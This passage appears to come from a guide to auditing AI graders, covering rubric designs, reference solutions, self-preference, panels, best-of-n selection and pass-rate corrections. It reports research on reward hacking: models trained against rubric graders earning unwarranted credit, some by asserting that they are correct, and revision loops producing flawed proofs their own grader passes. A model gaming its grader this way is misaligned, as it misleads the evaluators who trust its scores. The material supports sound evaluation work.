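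Many teams try to improve a grader with a more elaborate prompt. Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, compared five designs in April 2026. The simplest put the experts' whole rubric in one prompt. In the others, a model rewrote the rubric first, the grader judged each required item in a separate call, a model broke the rubric into weighted criteria, or a program called DSPy searched for the best wording using synthetic examples. The researchers tested them on school essays, responses to harmful requests, biology answers and logs of AI agents ordering DNA. These are the average errors for GPT-4.1, as a percentage of each scale:

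| Design | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Separate items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Weighted criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Searched wording | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The report recommends the whole rubric as the default, and the table supports this. The report's headline finding, that this design cuts error by 9 to 25 percentage points, is weaker support because the baselines also used a whole rubric. They ran it on less capable models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, so the reduction comes from changing the model, not the design.

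Some of the failures may also be specific to the prompts tested. With the wording found by search, four models had the same 18.8% error on the DNA orders, which suggests that the prompt made them all give much the same scores whatever they read. An elaborate design may fail badly without anyone noticing, so it needs checking against expert scores before use.

Separate items did help some weaker models, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%. None of the five models RAND tested are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and all five are now old.

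In the same study, GPT-4.1 with the whole rubric came closer to the experts' scores than three non-specialists per task with the same rubric. The difference was 3 percentage points on the essays and 1.5 on the biology answers, though the second could be chance. GPT-4.1 also cost less than a thousandth as much. With only three non-specialists per task, this was a small pilot.

Separate calls may also help when a rubric asks for several scores. Graders often let their overall impression influence every score, which examiners call the halo effect. On 125 essays, Sunkavalli found that asking for each score separately roughly halved the effect, from a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.16. Whether models show more halo than people is unclear. The pre-registered comparison narrowly suggested that they do, but it used different essays for models and people. When both scored the same essays, no model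 showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters.

### Reference solutions

A grader with a reference solution may simply compare the two texts instead of judging whether the work is right. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested this by supplying false solutions. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. To make the false solutions, another model changed the correct ones, for instance by flipping a sign or multiplying a number by ten. These are the results for the average of the five models' marks:

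| What the models received | Average error, share of available marks | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| Correct solution | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| False solution | 31.6% | 0.77 |

False reference solutions nearly quadrupled the grader's error compared with correct ones, but the ranking of answers stayed largely intact. A benchmark with some wrong references could therefore rank systems in roughly the right order while giving them badly wrong scores. Rank correlation alone would be a poor way to detect wrong references. A better test is to supply false references for a few solutions that experts have accepted and count how many lose their marks.

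Even a correct reference solution can lead graders to reject correct answers. With no solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that humans had given zero. A correct solution reduced this to two, but the number of fully correct answers that all five models gave zero rose from 9 to 12. In a question about how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard football field, the solution gave 9.4 yards, and the models rejected the more exact 9.361. A reference solution helps a grader catch wrong answers, but it may also need a stated tolerance or a list of acceptable alternatives.

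Marked examples can also mislead by lowering a grader's error while its ranking stays poor. Yeadon and colleagues also tested 55 scripts of short physics essays. Adding five example scripts with their marks cut the average error of the combined grades from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, less than the 6.8 marks by which human markers typically differed. But the rank correlation with the human average was still only 0.03, because the examples had shown the models what marks were typical without showing them which essays were better. The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, with a rank correlation of 0.05, so there was little for a grader to learn from this task.

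### Planted errors

Experts can also test a grader by putting known mistakes into good work. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They inserted errors, such as using a lemma without justifying it, that should lose a chosen number of points under the official-style marking scheme. This produced 48 flawed proofs with scores from 0 to 7. Two experts graded the proofs, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.76.

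None of the 14 models tested on these proofs reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without either, the best reached 0.53. With both, average grades were 1.4 points too high from Gemini 3 Pro, 1.8 too high from Qwen3.5-27B and 2.2 too high from Kimi K2.5, but 0.6 too low from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Taking the most common grade from 16 runs raised agreement by only about 5% over a single run, as expected if most of the error is systematic.

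A different way of using the extra runs worked better. The model first writes a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair the grades and their defences are, returning most often to those that look promising or uncertain, and chooses a final grade. For Gemini 3 Pro, kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63 and the average error fell from 1.4 points to 0.3. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best of the four models tested this way, kappa rose only from 0.64 to 0.66.

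These figures are uncertain because they come from 48 proofs of six problems. Planted mistakes may also differ from those models make themselves, which often stem from one misunderstanding that runs through the whole proof. But because the experimenter knows what each planted mistake is and how many points it should lose, the test shows which kinds of mistake a grader misses, which is hard to learn from an overall correlation.

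### Separating preference from quality

If a grader gives high scores to a related model's work, that work may simply be good. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, separate the possible causes with a statistical model. In simplified form:

score = overall level + grader's severity + system's quality + grader's preference for that system

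Suppose systems A and B come from different model families, and experts and a grader from each family score their work out of 100.

| | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Grader from family A | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Grader from family B | 64 | 60 | 4 |

Grader A favours its own family's system, overstating that system's lead by four points compared with the experts. Its raw scores hide this bias because they are 10 points lower than the experts' on average, so it still gives the system a lower score than grader B does. Grader B's scores are four points too low on average, and it understates the lead by four points. Without the expert scores, we would know that the two graders' estimates of the lead differ by eight points, but not how much of that difference comes from each grader.

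The full model estimates where the boundaries between scores fall on an underlying quality scale, so it doesn't assume that scores are evenly spaced. It also reports the uncertainty of each effect. Analysts can add terms for task difficulty or answer length, and can estimate how well graders would agree if they were all equally severe. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data in which graders appear to disagree strongly, mostly because some are harsher than others. Because the data are simulated, the example shows how to use the model but doesn't measure any real grader's bias.

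Longer solutions are sometimes better, so a test for length bias should check whether length still predicts a grader's score among solutions of equal quality. In the OpRaise study, for example, the AI marks rose with essay length while the human marks hardly did. Style can have a similar effect. The 13 wrong physics answers that got full marks from all five models typically had a plausible number, the right units and proper notation. Giving the models the correct solution corrected the marks for 11 of them. More generally, text that is irrelevant to a solution's quality can change its score.

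### How strong self-preference is

Many early estimates of self-preference compared the scores a model gave its own work with those it gave other models' work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that this confuses bias with quality, because the model's own work may be better. It instead measures how far a model's scores for its own work exceed a trusted judgement of the same work.

Estimates of self-preference that adjust for answer quality differ widely between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, that two older Claude models hardly did, and that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude graders also tended to favour other models in their families. *UDA* (2025) reports that models scored their own answers to a set of hard chat questions from 38% lower to 90% higher than other graders did. Those other graders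 were also models, not experts, so some of that range may reflect their errors.

More recent studies have found weaker favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, analysed 7,489 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and found that graders were modestly more lenient towards systems from their own model family, after allowing for each grader's strictness and each system's average performance. In Yeadon and colleagues' study of physics essays, human markers gave AI-written and student work almost identical average marks, while AI graders were harsher on the AI-written essays.

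Self-preference is therefore worth measuring for the grader and systems in use, because no general correction would suit every combination. The bias can extend to related models, so excluding a model from grading its own answers is not enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that graders favour models that behave similarly to them, regardless of which company made those models. The safest choice is a grader unrelated to any system in the comparison, but few strong graders may meet that condition, which is one reason to use several graders.

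### Panels and shared errors

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for panels. It combined three small models from different families, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel with GPT-4 at judging whether answers to factual questions matched a reference. On one set of questions, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4, at about a seventh of the cost. On another set, the gap between the panel's scores and human scores varied less across the systems being graded, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

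Part of the panel's advantage came from a poor GPT-4 prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.73, and Claude 3 Haiku alone reached 0.75. But nobody could have predicted that Haiku would do so well, and GPT-4 beat one of the small models on a different set. A panel protects against choosing a bad grader, which is useful when there are too few expert scores to find the best one.

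How much further a panel of graders helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each grader misjudges 20% of solutions and the panel takes a majority vote. In one case, the graders' errors are independent. In the other, every grader misjudges the same 10% of solutions, and each independently misjudges one in nine of the rest, which also totals 20%.

| Number of graders | Panel's error rate, independent errors | Panel's error rate, some shared errors |
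|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 9 | 2% | 10% |

Adding more graders cannot bring the error rate below 10% if they all misgrade the same solutions.

In the second case, any two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.44. Real graders can come close to this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models. As with several solutions to the same problem, shared errors make each addition worth less, so k graders whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth about this many independent ones:

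effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Those nine graders are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar graders could never raise that number above 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap: ten graders gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the same caution applies to the close agreement among the three models in OpRaise.

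Ignoring shared errors also makes a result look more certain than it is. In repeated samples from one dataset, with ten graders each comparing 100 pairs of answers, a test that counted all 1,000 votes separately found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

Averaging also doesn't remove a severity that most graders on a panel share. All but one of Sunkavalli's 12 graders scored the Portuguese essays lower than humans did, so the average of all 12 would still be 88 points too low. Each grader should be calibrated before the scores are combined, and a third or fourth grader is worth adding only if it is right on solutions that the others get wrong. This can be checked by counting how often each pair of graders is wrong on the same solution in the audit sample.

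Disagreement within a panel can be more informative than agreement about where its marks are wrong. On the physics questions, the 20% of answers on which the five models' marks differed most accounted for 59% of the panel's total error, so having a person mark those answers would remove more than half of the error. Yeadon and colleagues found that this worked well only for questions with a single right answer. For plots made with code, the models' disagreement was no better than chance at finding the panel's errors, and for essays it was worse than chance.

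## When solutions are chosen or trained for their score

People often audit a scorer on ordinary solutions, then use it to pick the highest-scoring of, say, 100 solutions or to train a model to score higher. Both uses favour solutions that the scorer overrates, so the agreement with experts found in the audit no longer applies.

### Keeping the best of many

Suppose a solution's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal curves. Quality is in standard deviations, with 0 as the average. If score and quality have a correlation of r, then

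expected quality = r² × score

If the correlation between score and quality is 0.80, the highest-scoring of 100 solutions scores about 3.1 on average, and its expected quality is 0.64 × 3.1, or about 2.0. The remaining 1.1 is error that raised its score.

| Best of | Score at r = 0.80 | Quality at r = 0.80 | Score at r = 0.50 | Quality at r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
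| 100 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

The less accurate scorer gives the higher top scores, because larger errors spread the scores out more. Choosing by score still helps in every row. A perfect scorer would find a solution of quality 2.5 among 100, and a scorer with a correlation of r achieves r times that gain. But the scorer is much less useful for comparing the top solutions with each other, since a correlation of 0.80 across all solutions falls to about 0.38 among the top 1% by score.

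### When large errors are not so rare

If scoring errors follow a normal curve, very large ones almost never happen, but real scorers can have flaws that produce them. Suppose the scorer with a correlation of 0.80 also has a loophole that adds 10 points to one solution in 200, whether good or bad.

| Best of | Expected quality without the loophole | Expected quality with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
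| 30 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Once there are more than about 40 solutions to choose from, adding more makes the highest-scoring one worse, because it is increasingly likely to have hit the loophole. An audit of 60 ordinary solutions would probably miss the problem, because 74% of such audits would include no solution that hit the loophole and would show the usual correlation of 0.80.

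Theorists study this problem as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of pushing a score higher depends on how quickly its errors become rarer as they get larger. If they become rarer slowly, so that the error distribution has a long tail, pushing the score higher can become useless or even harmful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more reassuring result for errors that are independent of quality and have thin enough tails. If quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of solutions scoring above a threshold then rises without limit as the threshold goes up.

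It is a strong assumption that a grader's errors are independent of a solution's quality, since the grader may well make its worst errors on bad work. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and still finds harmful cases, along with a benign one in which expected quality keeps rising while the correlation between score and quality falls to zero. A low correlation among the top scores therefore does not prove that selection has failed, and experts have to check how good those solutions are.

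### Retrying until something passes

With a pass-or-fail scorer, selection usually means generating solutions until one passes. If each attempt starts afresh, the first pass is a random draw from all the passing solutions the system could produce for that task. More attempts therefore raise the chance of getting a pass without making a passing solution more likely to be right. On the hard tasks in the earlier example, experts would accept 5% of all solutions and 32% of those that pass. If those tasks are equally hard, retrying could raise accuracy from 5% to at most 32%.

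Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give figures that allow a check with tasks of unequal difficulty. They describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval's short programming tasks with a simple model. On the easy 58% of tasks, 87% of its solutions are right, and on the hard 42%, 13% are. The tests accept every right solution and reject 75% of wrong ones. The rest follows by arithmetic:

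| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a pass | Tasks solved correctly | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 56% | 84% |
| 2 | 82% | 64% | 79% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% | 73% |
| 10 | 99% | 71% | 72% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 72% | 72% |

The 72% limit is the share of passes that are correct, averaged over all tasks. That share is 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. Passes become less reliable with more attempts because easy tasks soon pass, leaving mostly hard ones to attempt. On a hard task, each new attempt has a 13% chance of a correct solution and a 22% chance of a false pass. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct solution does good, two attempts are best.

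The experiments show the same pattern. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task from each model. They accepted solutions that passed the benchmark's own tests and used a much larger set of tests to determine which were correct. False passes became more common as the number of attempts rose. Weaker models produced more of them, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the harm of a false pass was set at four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

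These models are old and the tasks are short, so current systems will have different limits, but there is a limit for any scorer that accepts some wrong solutions. A formal proof checker has no such limit if the statement is right, so a system can usefully attempt the same proof thousands of times.

### The Cognitive Well

When a grader rejects a solution, many systems revise it to meet the grader's objections rather than start afresh. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2026) describes how this can go wrong.

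Their main example is a pipeline for olympiad problems that Huang and Yang published in 2025. A model writes a proof, checks it, fixes the mistakes it finds and checks again, for up to 30 rounds. The pipeline returns a proof only after the proof passes five checks in a row. When Luong and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, they ran it up to 100 times per problem, stopping once at least one run had returned a proof.

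On 28 of the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench, the pipeline returned a proof that its own grader had given full marks in five separate calls. According to Dang and colleagues, most of these proofs were completely wrong when judged against a reference solution. Experts gave the pipeline 24.8% of the available points, so at most seven of the 28 proofs earned full marks.

Dang and colleagues call this trap a Cognitive Well, in which revision settles on a flawed proof that solver and grader both treat as basically correct. They suspect that the exchange between solver and grader causes this. Each revision removes a flaw that the grader detected, so after many rounds the remaining flaws are mostly ones it fails to detect. The same model usually fills both roles, so both are likely to miss the same flaws.

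They also ran the old pipeline and examined one run closely. It returned proofs for 15 of the 30 problems. The benchmark's automated grader gave full marks to 14 of these proofs and zero to the other, which included an admission that it was incomplete and established only two partial results. Dang and colleagues put that proof through the pipeline's own check 20 more times, and it passed six times. After they deleted the admission, it never passed. When the proof passed, the checker had apparently assessed only whether the partial results were true.

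A proof that passes each check 30% of the time has a 0.24% chance of passing five in a row. If each of 100 runs produced one such proof, there would be a 22% chance that at least one passed all five.

One false pass among 15 accepted proofs is far fewer than the experts' marks on the earlier test would suggest. The grading probably explains part of the difference. Fourteen perfect proofs would earn 47% of the points, almost twice what experts had awarded, so the benchmark's grader may have passed some flawed proofs too.

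### Checking claims apart from the proof

As a remedy, Dang and colleagues propose testing a proof's doubtful claims separately. Their pipeline starts with four candidate proofs and accepts one only if it gets full marks in three separate gradings. If none does, a model picks up to three claims that the best attempts depend on. Fresh copies of the solver, which see neither the original problem nor the attempted proof, then try to prove both each claim and its negation. All but one of the solvers in the next round receive whatever was established, and the other starts from scratch. A disproved claim can show that a whole approach is hopeless, which a grader reading a fluent proof might miss.

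With Gemini 3 Pro, the new pipeline scored 67.1% on the advanced problems, at about $31 per problem. When it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, experts gave it more than twice the old pipeline's score. Experts also blind-graded one full run with each model, and Dang and colleagues found the experts' scores highly consistent with the benchmark grader's. Heavy revision against a grader therefore doesn't have to produce proofs that experts reject. The pipeline didn't use the benchmark's grader for its revisions, and that grader had a reference solution that wasn't available to the pipeline.

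The evidence that separate checking caused the improvement is weaker. In one test, the researchers reran problems that the pipeline had solved with the help of a proved claim, this time without that step. Scores on six problems fell from full marks to zero. But the researchers had chosen those problems because the first run succeeded, so some would probably have failed on a second run even with that step.

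In another test, the solver tried to settle 73 extracted claims, both with and without the original problem and two earlier attempts in view. It settled 30 claims in isolation and 25 with the extra material, which fits the idea that seeing a flawed proof makes its parts harder to judge. But only ten claims were settled under both conditions. Twenty were settled only in isolation and 15 only with the extra material, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

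Dang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the grader that agrees best with experts may be the wrong one to use for deciding when a system should stop revising. They compared their own strict grader with the benchmark's on 1,000 expert-graded proofs, counting a score of 6 or 7 as a pass.

| | Strict grader | Benchmark's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category, out of four | 28.1% | 59.4% |
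| Bad proofs passed | 17.2% | 31.7% |
| Good proofs failed | 26.1% | 6.2% |

A false fail makes the pipeline do another round of work, but a false pass ends the search with a bad proof. Another version of the strict grader that could also read three of the pipeline's earlier attempts agreed with experts far more often than the plain version (49.8%). But it also passed more bad proofs (26.9%), and the pipeline did worse with it.

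### Training against a reward model

Training can do more damage than choosing among finished solutions because it can make a very rare fault common. Relatedly, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the tails, picking the best of n avoids the most severe failures that training allows.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a model that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human labels were expensive, the researchers let a large reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and used these either to pick the best of n answers or to train GPT-3 models. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models'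 scores kept improving. For the best of n, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual output, and α and β are constants for each reward model. The score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Training gave a similar curve, with log d replacing the last d in the formula.

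Normally distributed, independent errors cannot produce such a fall, as the first table in this section shows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute it mainly to answers that differ too much from those the reward model learned from. If so, collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model should help. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that doing this k times during optimization adds βd log k to the final score. Retraining does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from independent noise.

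No person judged the answers in these experiments, and the models are long obsolete. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise-and-fall curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

### Training against rubric graders

Developers now often train models on open-ended tasks by having a grader check each answer against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers on the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

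Before training, the grader GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. During training, the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

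The 83% and the 65% have different bases, because the second figure covers only new credit. But training produces new credit, so the agreement measured beforehand gave little warning. The grader made ordinary mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the answer only implied, and training mostly produced more of the same.

The rubrics were incomplete, so a better grader did not solve the problem. On the medical questions, panel members using the rubric preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

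*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger reversal on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

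The paper attributes the problem to the usual practice of adding up points, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed essential one. Edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases support this explanation. Merely naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. The researchers then grouped related criteria, gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them, and added conditions that void a group's credit. After training with this scheme, the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8, which is better than 26.0 but still well below the untrained model's score.

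Models judged the answers in both studies, even where physicians wrote the criteria, so neither study measures what experts would think of the answers. The harm also varies by task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine, but they chose the trained one almost every time in creative and other writing tasks.

Training can also raise scores until a rubric no longer distinguishes between answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which all eight answers to the same prompt got full credit in 41.2% of cases. Some answers had earned credit by asserting that they were correct. The researchers revised the grader so that it had to quote supporting text before it could credit a criterion about content.

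### Keeping one scorer apart

The practical rule is to keep at least one scorer that is never used for selection or training, and to have experts re-audit the highest scores after each new batch of selected solutions or stretch of training.

The separate scorer should use different criteria from the training grader, as well as a different model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores from the same judge rose on the training-style rubrics but fell on the physicians' criteria, so a new judge using only the training-style rubrics could have missed the loss. A judge from the training grader's model family detected the loss but underestimated it.

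*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows how to use such a scorer. Every 20 training steps, the researchers score the model's answers to a separate set of prompts with both the training grader and a stronger grader from another family. If one grader is just harsher, its scores are lower throughout. If the training grader's scores rise while the other's fall, the model is learning to score well with the training grader rather than to give better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a cheaper warning sign, which measures how closely a model's normal answers resemble those it writes when shown the rubric. In their runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

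Once a team uses a separate scorer to choose a model, its score is no longer an independent check on that model. For example, if a team saves 20 equally good versions of a model during training and keeps the one with the best separate score, that score will be about 3.7 points too high on average when the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The team can still choose this way, but it needs to test the chosen version on fresh tasks to report how good it is.

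The expert audit should cover the solutions that people will use. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) chose its training grader by comparing five candidates with three stronger models on 40 answers from the untrained model. Such a check can rule out a poor grader with little effort, but it should be repeated on answers from the trained model. Experts should review a random sample of the selected or highest-scoring solutions, blind and mixed with other solutions as before. If they accept 51 of 60 in one round and 42 of 60 in the next, acceptance has fallen by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so 60 reviews per round can detect only a large decline.

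When the audit finds a new exploit, developers can add a criterion against it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that writes new penalties during training as it detects exploits. Each new criterion changes what the model learns to satisfy, so experts need to review the top-scoring solutions again after the next round.

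## Correcting results with a small expert sample and deciding what experts should see

An analyst can still use a scorer that is too generous or too harsh. If an audit has measured the scorer's errors well enough, the analyst can remove their average effect and estimate the result experts would have given. The audit also helps the analyst decide which solutions experts should review.

### Correcting a pass rate

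The pass rate formula in the first section can be rearranged as

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × base rate

The first term is the pass rate the scorer would report if every solution were bad. Subtracting it and dividing by the bracket gives an estimate of the base rate:

corrected rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, an observed pass rate of 60% becomes 0.40 ÷ 0.75, or 53%, and an observed 30% becomes 0.10 ÷ 0.75, or 13%. The lower rate falls further because more of the solutions behind it are bad and could pass by mistake. An observed rate below 20% would give a negative result, which means the true share of good solutions is close to zero or the audit underestimated the specificity.

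Two researchers, Rogan and Gladen, published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model-based graders and add a confidence interval. The interval has to allow for three sources of chance: which solutions the scorer graded, which bad solutions were in the audit and which good ones were. The variance of the corrected rate is about

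[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + b² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate over n solutions, b is the corrected rate, q₀ is the specificity and q₁ the sensitivity. The audit contains m₀ solutions that experts rejected and m₁ that they accepted.

Suppose the observed 60% comes from 1,000 solutions, and the audit has 100 solutions of each kind. The corrected result is 53%, give or take 7 percentage points. An interval calculated from the raw scores alone would run from 57% to 63% and exclude the corrected value. Scoring a million more solutions would narrow the margin only to about 6 points, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the audit.

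The same audit corrects the observed 30% to 13%, plus or minus 10 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so the audit needs more bad solutions. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the reviews, experts would review about 165 bad solutions and 35 good ones, which cuts the margin to 8 points. An organiser can't know the experts' verdicts in advance, but can get closer to this split by choosing harder or easier tasks.

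Small audits need one more adjustment. If the scorer rejects all 20 bad solutions in an audit, its estimated specificity is 100%, and the formula treats that estimate as certain. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, which changes 20 out of 20 to 21 out of 22, or 95%.

In 10,000 simulated evaluations with 200 expert labels each, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values where the scorer's errors cancelled out. In one of their examples, about 200 labels bring the interval under 10 percentage points, but the corrected rate there is zero, so the interval can't extend downwards. With the same scorer and an observed rate of 50%, 200 evenly split labels leave an interval about 21 points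 wide.

### When experts alone would do better

The experts' reviews also give a direct estimate of the base rate, which is the share of randomly chosen solutions that they accept. The pass-rate correction doesn't use this estimate, so it can be less precise than the estimate alone. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction helps, assuming equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited automated scores. Even at a base rate of 50%, the best case, both rates must be above about 85%. When both are 90%, the correction helps for base rates between 17% and 83%.

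Hard tasks often fall outside that range. Suppose experts review 200 random solutions from a set where 5% are good, and the scorer has 90% sensitivity and specificity. The experts' acceptance rate has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, compared with 5 for the corrected pass rate.

Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. The older GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another set of chatbot answers, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the grader.

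### Comparing systems with different error rates

If a team audits a scorer once and applies the same correction to every system, the correction cannot fix a wrong ranking. When two systems are compared, it divides the observed gap between them by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which can widen the gap but never reverse it.

In the first section's example, a system with a true rate of 40% scored 42%, and a rival with a true rate of 36% scored 45% because the scorer's specificity on the rival's work was only 80%. Correcting both scores with the scorer's error rates for the first system gives 40% and 44%, which increases the rival's false lead from 3 points to 4. Correcting the rival's score with the scorer's error rates for the rival gives its true rate, 36%.

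Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Two graders marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points:

| | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
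| One correction for both systems | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate correction for each system | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The intervals around the shared corrections excluded zero, so a reader would have confidently concluded that the worse system was better. Separate corrections avoided this false confidence, but their intervals were about 100 points wide, which made them useless in practice. On Gemma's answers, sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for one grader and 1.18 for the other. For a scorer that passed solutions at random, the sum would be 1, and the correction would divide by zero.

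Fiedler recommends reporting this sum minus 1, known as Youden's J, for each system, along with the difference between systems. In biology the difference was clearly too large for a shared correction. In mathematics the problem was harder to see because the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The true gap between the two systems was only 0.3 points, but a shared correction put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, depending on the grader, with intervals that excluded zero.

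Failing to find a difference in error rates is therefore poor evidence that there is none. Dubois and colleagues describe a stricter test, which sets a range of negligible differences beforehand and requires the whole interval for the difference to fall within it. Few small audits will pass this test, so it is safer to audit each system separately.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that includes the grader's error rates in the estimate and can divide the solutions into groups with different rates. This addresses the same problem within one system, but each group needs enough expert labels of its own.

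### Prediction-powered inference

A simpler correction measures how much experts and the scorer differ on average and adds that difference to the automated result. It works for points as well as passes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method, and for an average score the formula is

estimate = mean automated score on all solutions + mean of (expert score − automated score) on the audited ones

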